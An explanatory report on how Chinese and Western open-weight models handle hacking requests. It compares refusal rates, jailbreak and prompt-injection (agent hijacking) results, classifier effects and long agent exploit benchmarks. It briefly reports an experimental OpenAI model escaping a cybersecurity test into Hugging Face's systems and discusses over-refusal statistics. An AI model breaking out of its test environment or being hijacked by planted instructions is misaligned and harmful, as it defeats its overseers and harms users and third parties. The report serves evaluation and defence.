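# Safeguards in Chinese open-weight AI models and their use in cybersecurity work

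## Open-weight models, refusals and penetration testing

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies publish the most capable models of this kind, and evaluators report that several of them help with hacking tasks that American commercial services block. This makes the models useful to both criminals and the professionals who test and defend computer systems.

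A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they encode whatever it can do. A developer that publishes them releases a working model as a set of files. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's servers. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, describes closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) as having private parameters and being accessible only through interfaces that the developer controls.

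News reports often use "open source" loosely to describe downloadable models. The formal definition of open-source AI, set by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, requires developers to release the code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that most open-weight models don't meet this definition because their developers keep datasets or training methods to themselves. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the developer loses control of the model as soon as the weights are released.

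People can use an open-weight model through a hosted service or run it themselves, and the safeguards they encounter depend on how they access the model as well as on the model itself. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface in October 2026, and promised in the Kimi announcement to release the weights by 4 November. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon's customers can use its Ergo model on Bedrock, the company's cloud platform, or download the weights and run them on their own hardware.

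### The main families

The most relevant Chinese model families are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and GLM, from Zhipu AI (known as Z.ai outside China). DeepSeek and MiniMax are named after their developers. Western families include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and the Mistral models, from the French company of that name. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Cloud companies often host several families. For example, eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* lists Gemma, Mistral, MiniMax, Moonshot and Qwen models added to Bedrock in one batch.

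Chinese models lead among open-weight models, though by less than they did before Ergo's release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. An index of general ability gives only a rough idea of hacking skill.

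The weaker open-weight models score far below the leaders. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Amazon measured 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2% for Ergo and 3.7% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A security team choosing an open-weight model for difficult work therefore has few candidates, and until Ergo, most of the strong ones were Chinese. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

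### One request, two routes

A security tester who finds an old version of some software on a client's server might ask a model to help check whether a flaw in it can be exploited in practice.

Requests to a closed model are tied to an account, which the provider can restrict, close, or give wider permissions after checking who holds it. A classifier, a separate program that is often a smaller model, then reads each request and sorts it as allowed or not allowed. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users whose messages set off the classifier saw the chat pause, with a notice that safeguards had flagged the message as related to cybersecurity or biology. The service then fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of TechCrunch's coverage.

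If a request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse it. During training, developers reward the model for refusing certain kinds of request, so it tends to refuse them in use, but it may answer a request on one occasion and refuse the same request on another.

Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests over time. A single question about old server software looks ordinary, but a provider that sees several hundred of them aimed at one hospital's network addresses can ban the account. The order of these layers varies between services, and some classifiers read the model's answers as well as the user's messages.

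The provider can also change the layers after release. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it added a classifier against a particular jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The new protection reached every user of the service at once. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

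When a tester downloads an open-weight model and runs it on an office machine, the requests stay on that machine. The developer can't see patterns of use or ban an account, and no classifier runs unless the tester installs one. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which UK AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often easily reverse. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies or push corrections to them.

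Account checks, classifiers and monitoring are system-level safeguards, which surround the model and work only where someone runs them. The trained tendency to refuse is a model-level safeguard, and it ships with the weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 launched in August 2026 with both kinds. The company listed two system-level safeguards, screening of risky requests and monitoring of the model's work, and one model-level safeguard, training to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews's summary, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Writing for Anthropic, a competitor, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", but granted that its abilities could also help defenders.

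Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related data from the training material while keeping general coding skills, AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This reduces what the model can do without changing its willingness to help, so it may agree to a task and then do it badly. The limitation remains in the weights when they are published, which is presumably why it appeals to developers of open-weight models, but a test that counts refusals will not detect it.

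Confusing the model with the finished application leads to odd rules. De Gregorio's example is watermarking, which hides a mark in a model's output so that others can recognise it. A law can require the developer of an open-weight model to build in watermarking, but a user can often remove it. De Gregorio would put such duties on whoever runs the application.

Those operators can still add safeguards. A company that runs an open-weight model for its staff can require a login, keep logs and add a classifier. It also decides what the model is allowed to access, which matters more when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the isolated environment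 it runs in. An honest company will often want such limits for its own protection, but an attacker can run the same weights without the usage controls, and this asymmetry is the main worry about open release.

Self-hosting has advantages unrelated to refusals. UK AISI lists several: no data goes back to the provider, users can adapt the model to a particular task, and nobody else can alter or retire it while they depend on it. A tester with a list of a client's unfixed weaknesses has good reason to keep it off other people's servers. So choosing an open-weight model is weak evidence that a user wanted fewer refusals.

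### Why defenders' requests look like attackers' requests

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A contract agreed beforehand sets out which machines they may attack and when. They map the network, look for out-of-date software and weak passwords, and then try to get in. Usually they have to show that a flaw is real, which may require an exploit, meaning code or input that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised control or access. At the end, they give the owner a report on what to repair.

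Malware analysts take malicious programs apart to learn what they do, which servers they contact and what traces could identify them on other machines. Incident responders work during or after a break-in. They reconstruct the intruder's path from logs and leftover files, then remove the intruder's access. Both jobs involve handling working malicious code, and an analyst who wants a model to explain such code has to include it in the prompt.

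An intruder does many of the same things as a penetration tester. Mapping a network is the same task whether or not its owner has agreed to it, and a person who wants to improve a piece of malware also begins by understanding it. The two differ in permission and purpose, but neither can be confirmed from the request, because an attacker can falsely claim to have a contract. Requests that a defender and an attacker could both make in the same words are called dual-use requests, and they can't be told apart by their wording. Better information about the person asking would help, so some closed providers run trusted access schemes that loosen cyber safeguards for users they have checked.

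In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative enough to "block most cyber work". It says it is still trying to reduce false alarms on secure coding. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran quoted by Сизов, complained that asking for secure code was enough to trigger Fable's restrictions.

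Refusals can hinder people responding to a security incident. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall writes that when Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

### Two error rates

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by stopping a legitimate one. Each failure has its own rate. The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers:

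$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests answered}}{\text{all harmful requests in the test}}$$

A false refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request, and its rate has a different denominator:

$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{legitimate requests refused}}{\text{all legitimate requests in the test}}$$

Lower is better for both the compliance rate on harmful requests and the false refusal rate. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of 0% but a false refusal rate of 100%. On a test made up only of harmful requests, that model would score the same as one that refuses only harmful requests.

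Here is an invented example. A developer tests two versions of a model on 100 harmful and 200 legitimate requests.

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests answered | 30 of 100 (30%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Legitimate requests refused | 20 of 200 (10%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The new version refuses more harmful requests than the old one, but also more legitimate ones. Whether it is better overall depends on who uses it. Suppose 2% of real requests are harmful, so that 10,000 requests include 200 harmful and 9,800 legitimate ones. If the test rates hold, the old version would answer 60 harmful requests and refuse 980 legitimate ones, while the new version would answer 24 and refuse 3,430. The change would prevent 36 harmful answers but add 2,450 refusals of legitimate requests, or about 68 for each harmful answer prevented. That could be worthwhile if the 36 answers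 would have led to attacks on hospitals, but may not be if the same material is easy to find with a web search.

Both rates also depend on which requests the evaluator labels harmful. Suppose 50 of the 200 legitimate requests are dual-use, and the new version refuses 40 of them. If a stricter evaluator labels all 50 harmful, the false refusal rate drops from 35% to 20% (30 of 150) and the compliance rate rises from 12% to about 15% (22 of 150), although the model has not changed. Because a large share of ordinary cybersecurity work is dual-use, two careful teams can publish quite different rates for the same model.

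Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an answer. A model may give only part of what the user wanted, or agree to help but produce code that does not run. Compliance rates measure only a model's willingness to help, so evaluators have to test its competence separately.

### What "permissive" can mean

People call a model permissive for at least three reasons, and they do not always say which one they have in mind.

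An open-weight model may refuse fewer requests because its developer rewarded refusals less during training, or rewarded them only on some subjects. To check this, an evaluator has to run the unmodified weights without a system prompt, filters or other added software.

A model can also be permissive because it has no system-level safeguards. This is true of every self-hosted model, including gpt-oss, Ergo, DeepSeek and Qwen, until its operator adds some. It often complicates comparisons between a closed service and downloaded weights. If the service blocks a request that the downloaded model answers, a classifier may have blocked it before the closed model could respond. The result fairly describes what users will encounter, but it is weak evidence about how the two companies trained their models, and even weaker evidence about Chinese and American developers in general.

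Alternatively, a user may have modified the model. Altering published weights takes far less money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and people share their altered copies, often under names close to the original. An altered copy that refuses nothing shows that the developer's safeguard could be undone, but not how often the original refused.

A permissive licence covers what people may do with a model's files, such as copying them, changing them or selling a product built on them, and not how often the model refuses requests. GeekWire reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026) opens by describing the works it covers as "intended to be used permissively".

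The licence for the open-weight model GLM-5.3 allows local use, modification and commercial use. It is not the MIT licence, a short and very permissive one common in software, as the German site KIberblick noted in *GLM-5.3* (2026). According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. A small firm that downloads GLM-5.3 for penetration testing needs no such review.

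## Tests that put single harmful requests to the models

The simplest way to test a model's safeguards is to send it one harmful request, without tools or follow-up questions, and record whether it answers. Evaluators repeat this with a fixed list of requests, and a person or a second model grades the replies. Most published comparisons of Chinese and American models use this method because it needs few resources.

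Many of these tests mix hacking with other subjects, and refusal rates can vary greatly by subject, so the overall score is a poor guide to how a model responds to hacking requests. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), for example, DeepSeek refused 90.3% of English-language political prompts about China but 11.1% of those about other countries.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how replies are graded. Some evaluators search replies for stock refusal phrases, which is quick but unreliable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this method with judgements of what each reply did. Phrase-matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with a judged rate of 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. Claude Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally, so phrase-matching missed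 some of them and found a rate of 7.0%, compared with a judged rate of 11.5%.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and part of the standards institute NIST, published an early comparison of three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the US reference models answered 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

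The gap between R1-0528's 94% and the American models' 8% is too large to be a quirk of grading, but the 94% covers only requests that used a jailbreak, not plain requests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. Three of the four American models are closed, so CAISI could reach them only through services that may have had their own safeguards. The fourth, gpt-oss, is open-weight and would make a fairer comparison, but the 8% is a single figure for all four models.

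By July 2026, CAISI had a much more favourable result for a Chinese model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators wrote 30 cyber requests covering attack planning, exploit development, sabotage and ways around common defences. Each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, so that none would be dual-use. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests.

CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each reply contained, and the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's replies.

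CAISI has an interest in the outcome of these comparisons. When it released the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. The GLM-5.2 result is therefore harder to dismiss, because CAISI had little reason to favor a Chinese model.

The two results don't show that Chinese models in general improved between 2025 and 2026. They involve models from different developers, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. The GLM-5.2 result also has limited relevance to cybersecurity work because the requests stated a malicious purpose, which a penetration tester wouldn't have and a criminal would have no reason to reveal. In CAISI's agent tests, where the tasks were not framed as overtly malicious, GLM-5.2 never refused to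 develop exploits.

### What 30 requests can resolve

A test of 30 requests can distinguish a model that refuses nearly everything from one that answers nearly everything, but it can't measure a compliance rate precisely. Suppose a model answers 3 of the 30, or 10%. If the requests were a random sample of all similar requests, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 26%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, calculated here with the Wilson formula, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook method:

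$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate (0.10), $n$ is the number of requests (30) and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The same formula gives these ranges for other invented results:

| Requests answered | Compliance rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 3 of 30 | 10% | 3.5% to 26% |
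| 8 of 30 | 27% | 14% to 44% |
| 28 of 30 | 93% | 79% to 98% |
| 30 of 300 | 10% | 7% to 14% |

A model that answers 3 harmful requests and one that answers 8 could plausibly have the same underlying answer rate, so ranking them on that difference would be unreliable. Even a model that refuses every request in the test could have a true answer rate of around one in ten. But chance can't explain a difference as large as 3 against 28.

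The intervals also don't account for error from the choice of requests. Evaluators choose their requests deliberately, and models might refuse another team's 30 more or less often. Adding more requests of the same kind would narrow the intervals without reducing this error.

### Agent hijacking is a separate property

The 2025 DeepSeek announcement also reports that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. This figure measures agent hijacking, not refusal of harmful user requests. CAISI explains that in agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. NIST reports that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment.

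A refusal test checks whether the model declines a user's harmful request, while a hijacking test checks whether it carries out a user's harmless request and ignores the planted instructions. Hijacking harms the user, so resistance to it is useful to everyone, including criminals who run their own agents.

A model can resist hijacking without refusing harmful requests. GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an exploit as an agent, but when CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on it, choosing the best for each combination of malicious task and type of data, none succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system kept refining, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

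An incident responder who points an agent at files from a compromised machine is giving it text that the intruder may have written, and that text could hijack the agent. A model that refuses nothing may be convenient for this work, but it is dangerous if it is easy to hijack.

### Differences among Chinese models

Two security vendors have each compared several Chinese models, in tests that were not specific to hacking. Both companies sell products that protect or govern AI systems, so they benefit when customers worry about models' built-in safeguards.

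Holistic AI, a San Francisco company, sent each model about 300 harmful, policy-sensitive and neutral prompts. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reported two scores. The safe-response rate is the share of replies that stayed within bounds when prompts were harmful or borderline, and jailbreak resistance is the share of attacks that failed.

| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreak resistance |
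| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 42% |

The Chinese models' scores differ by up to about 20 points on plain prompts and up to 68 points under attack. The best of them matched Claude. DeepSeek's 87% is far higher than the 6% of jailbroken requests that R1-0528 resisted in CAISI's test two months earlier. The model versions, requests and attacks all differed, so this comparison can't establish how much DeepSeek improved.

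F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, publishes a monthly index called CASI (no relation to CAISI). It measures how well models resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections, the technique behind agent hijacking, that try to make them produce harmful or policy-violating output. A higher score means more resistance. In July 2026, Qwen3.5-397B scored 81.13, MiniMax-M2 about 80, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 73.80 and GLM-5.2 46.58. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score overall, 93.08.

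Both vendors found about as much variation within Alibaba's Qwen family as between Chinese companies. In Holistic AI's test, the two Qwen models' scores for jailbreak resistance differed by 52 points. In F5's index, the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 31, about 50 points below the larger version. Describing "Qwen" or "Chinese models" as safe or unsafe is therefore of little use to a security team, which would need results for the exact version it plans to run.

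GLM-5.2 scored low on F5's index, but CAISI reported the same month that the model refused most malicious cyber requests, even under a jailbreak. The difference may be due to scope, since CAISI's 30 requests were all about hacking and F5's index covers harmful output more generally. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the US models did, which could lower its score on an index that mixes subjects.

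The attacks also differed, and a model that resists one set may fail against another. An index score isn't a refusal rate, so GLM-5.2's 46.58 doesn't mean that it answered 53% of F5's requests. F5 gives no breakdown by subject, so it's hard to tell which of these differences matters most.

F5 also scores models on resistance to sustained attacks on agents, and these scores often conflict with those on its main index. Qwen3.5-122B scored 31 on the main index but 89.81 on this one, which placed it among the ten best models tested. Since two measures from one company can differ this much, it is not very surprising that F5's results disagree with CAISI's.

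### Results under stronger attacks

How hard the evaluator tries can change the verdict completely. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case, because several groups have tested it.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an audit for Anzen Research, reports results from StrongREJECT, a standard test that uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Lower scores mean more resistance. On this test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the hardest of the four models to jailbreak, with a score of 0.032, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.048, GPT-4o at 0.053 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.203.

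FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Security Stress Test*. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, including those about cyberattacks, but FAR.AI's jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability. GLM-5.2, by contrast, tended to give less detail under the public jailbreaks that CAISI tried.

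Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) also found a large drop. Under adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behaviour, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but Concordia, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, designed and ran the tests and says DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings. The result deserves some weight because it is unflattering to the developer that paid for the study.

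FAR.AI and Concordia probably give a better picture of what a determined attacker could do than the fixed tests, because developers can train their models against published prompts. An old prompt set may then stop working without the model becoming much safer in general. The fixed tests are more informative about casual misuse by people who copy prompts they find online.

CAISI's jailbreak tests used only prompts and did not change the models' weights, so CAISI calls the results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model.

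### What Chinese evaluators have found

Like the US government, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, has found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In November 2025 it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Unlike the vendors' tests, these dealt directly with malicious code. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

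CAICT found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests under advanced prompt attacks, and resisted 53.7% of the time when testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. Within about two months of each other, American and Chinese state evaluators both concluded that attacks could easily bypass the safeguards of leading Chinese models. CAICT tested no American models, so its figures can't show whether the Chinese models were worse.

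Concordia compares open-weight and closed models on a platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers around the world. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, used 31 jailbreak methods. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families did so consistently. Closed models as a group were about as safe overall as open-weight models, which scored notably lower only in biology.

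Safeguards seem to have improved since. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the first quarter's results showed safeguards against misuse improving and safety against loss of control stagnating. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, Concordia announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold. These findings are compatible because the indices reflect what models can do as well as how often they refuse, so a model that refuses somewhat more often can still pose a greater risk if it is far better at hacking.

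### Western open-weight models

The limited evidence, little of which concerns hacking, doesn't show a clear difference between Chinese and Western open-weight models in how often they refuse harmful requests. If Chinese models refuse less because of something about Chinese developers, Western models should refuse noticeably more often in the same tests.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, averaged several safety benchmarks for three open-weight models and Claude. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 93.55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 78.90, which fits the expected pattern. But Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude and slightly better than Nemotron. Three of the four models refused 96% to 99% of the prompts in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. With scores this high and close together, the test has become too easy to be useful for comparing the models.

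Mistral's models tend to do badly on these tests. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested refusals in several languages and found that a Mistral model had the lowest refusal rate in English of four models, including one from DeepSeek. The requests weren't specific to cybersecurity, and the result for one model can't be generalized to all of Mistral's models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is consistent with these results, though it grades companies' safety practices rather than testing refusals. Mistral came last of nine developers with a score of 0.33, behind DeepSeek (0.47), Alibaba (0.87) and Z.ai (0.88). Meta scored higher overall (1.32), but its D- for current harms was below the C- that Z.ai and Alibaba each received. The American closed-model developers Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places.

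A fair test of whether a model's country of origin affects its safeguards would give the same cyber requests to Mistral, gpt-oss, Nemotron and Ergo as to Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, with every model running from its original weights.

### How the hosting route changes the result

The same request to the same model may get an answer through one service and a refusal through another. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* points out that benchmarks often combine blocks by a classifier and refusals by the model in one rate. When Claude Opus 5 was sent a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, a classifier blocked 17.4% of them and the model refused another 6.2%, so almost three-quarters of the apparent over-caution came from the classifier.

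Results can be even more lopsided for cybersecurity requests. In *CyberDualEval*, a test of agents, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) attributed 99.5% of closed models' refusals to providers' filters. GLM-5.3 refused nothing, and all ten of MiMo's refusals came from the company hosting it.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested models on questions about companies' annual reports, a task unrelated to hacking. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when they went through Moonshot's own API. Spörer then sent identical requests through a third-party service that passed them to Moonshot's systems, and Kimi answered all 20.

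Eight of the refused questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes Xi Jinping, so the filter was probably reacting to political content. Another six concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Spörer concludes that evaluators should attribute refusals to the combination of a model and the service used to reach it. Three other Chinese models in the study never refused, but Spörer reached them only through third-party services, so their developers' own interfaces might have blocked some questions.

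Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 shows how much a filter can distort a safety test. Agarwal used XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that look similar on the surface. When another company hosted the official weights without an added filter, Kimi K3 refused 86.5% of the unsafe requests and 4% of the safe ones. Through Moonshot's service, with its filter active, the refusal rates were 98% for unsafe requests and 70% for safe ones.

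Kimi K3 appears extremely cautious and nearly useless for sensitive work when tested through Moonshot's service. When the weights are tested directly, the model is fairly well calibrated and answers about one unsafe request in seven. Agarwal attributes the difference mainly to the filter, because most of the safe prompts sent through Moonshot's service returned empty replies, which suggests that something had blocked them.

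The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which Spörer also found using identical requests. The model's reasoning mode was on for Moonshot's service and off for the hosted weights, which could also have changed its behaviour. The audit's appendix gives XSTest figures that conflict with the main text.

American services have similar problems. In the same audit, filters blocked 757 of 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model scored 26.4% on the full set and 65.1% on the questions that got through. An evaluator who overlooked the filters would have badly underestimated the model's knowledge of biology.

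In its GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers switched on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers with no added safeguards. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models' training, and CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results.

Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with and without added guardrails. The guardrails raised the model's resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the subject, with the largest gain in biology. The model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study when it had guardrails, but broke safety rules much more often without them.

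## Tests of agents on long hacking tasks

A single-request test ends with the model's first reply, but an agent building an exploit may run commands, read the output and change its approach for hours. It can refuse at any step or not at all, so evaluators need to record when and why the agent stopped.

### Counting refusals over hundreds of messages

To assess GLM-5.2, CAISI used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark based on recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In each task, the agent receives a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch for the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI allowed each model up to 300 messages per task and counted the messages it completed before it refused to continue or a safeguard blocked it. A model's score is its average count across the tasks, so a lower score means that safeguards intervened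 earlier.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 tasks. This is a small sample, and by the Wilson formula, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 28% on similar tasks. But according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a different set used by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark on it.

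An average message count combines how often safeguards stop a model with how late they stop it. Suppose safeguards stop one model at message 150 on all 10 tasks, and stop another before its first message on five tasks but let it run to message 300 on the other five. Both models average 150 messages. The second is useful to a penetration tester on half the tasks, while the first could be useful on all of them or none, depending on whether it finishes the exploits before it is stopped.

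Saebo and colleagues used a design that shows more of this detail. CyberDualEval has 430 tasks, each with a flawed piece of software, and splits each task into three phases:

- In the analysis phase, the agent looks for a flaw in the code and explains it.
- In the proof-of-concept phase, it gets a description of the flaw and has to show that the flaw is real, for example by crashing the program.
- In the exploit phase, it has to use the flaw to do something an attacker would want, such as running code on the target or stealing a secret.

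The agent starts each phase afresh, so a refusal in one doesn't affect the next. This gives 1,290 results per model, each from a run limited to five million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Saebo and colleagues recorded a refusal if the provider's service blocked the agent or switched it to a weaker model, or if the agent printed a marker they had told it to use when declining for safety reasons. They also read the transcripts of agents that stopped without submitting anything, because an agent that gives up can look like one that refuses.

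Closed models varied enormously in how much work they did before a refusal:

| Closed model | Average tokens used before a refusal |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 262 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1,538 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26,533 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 246,873 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 367,169 |

In 12 phases that ended in a refusal, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. In six of them, the model had left a finished exploit. Counting only refusals would make all 12 phases look like successes for the safeguards.

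### What the Chinese models refused

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 on ExploitBench and The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising or testing attacks). In The Last Ones, the agent starts with a foothold in a fictional company's network and works through a 32-step attack on about 20 machines. In their preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

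This finding is less precise than the one on GLM-5.2 because it doesn't include a count of refusals or messages, but it covers a different kind of work. K3 attempted both to exploit a known flaw in a browser engine, which is a common research exercise, and to move from machine to machine through a company's network, which looks much more like a real break-in.

UK AISI / CAISI first published their tests of K3 on 23 July, before the planned release of the weights, and say that the hosting setup limited which evaluations they could run. They don't say whether a filter was active during the tests. This matters because Agarwal's audit found that the filter on Moonshot's own service had a large effect on refusals.

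DeepSeek V4-Pro is the only Chinese model reported to have refused agent tasks in the government tests. UK AISI gave it five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which ranged in difficulty from problems for people with little security experience to problems for experts. V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering tasks, which involve working out what a program does without its source code. The refusals were too inconsistent to hinder the evaluation, and UK AISI describes its tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

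V4-Pro's few refusals were on reverse engineering tasks, which are routine defensive work for malware analysts. UK AISI didn't use DeepSeek's own service, where any filter could have produced more refusals.

Newer Chinese models behaved much the same in CyberDualEval. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro had a combined refusal rate of about 0.4%, with DeepSeek refusing five of its 1,290 phases. The seven closed models had a combined rate of 62%, and five of them refused every proof-of-concept and exploit phase.

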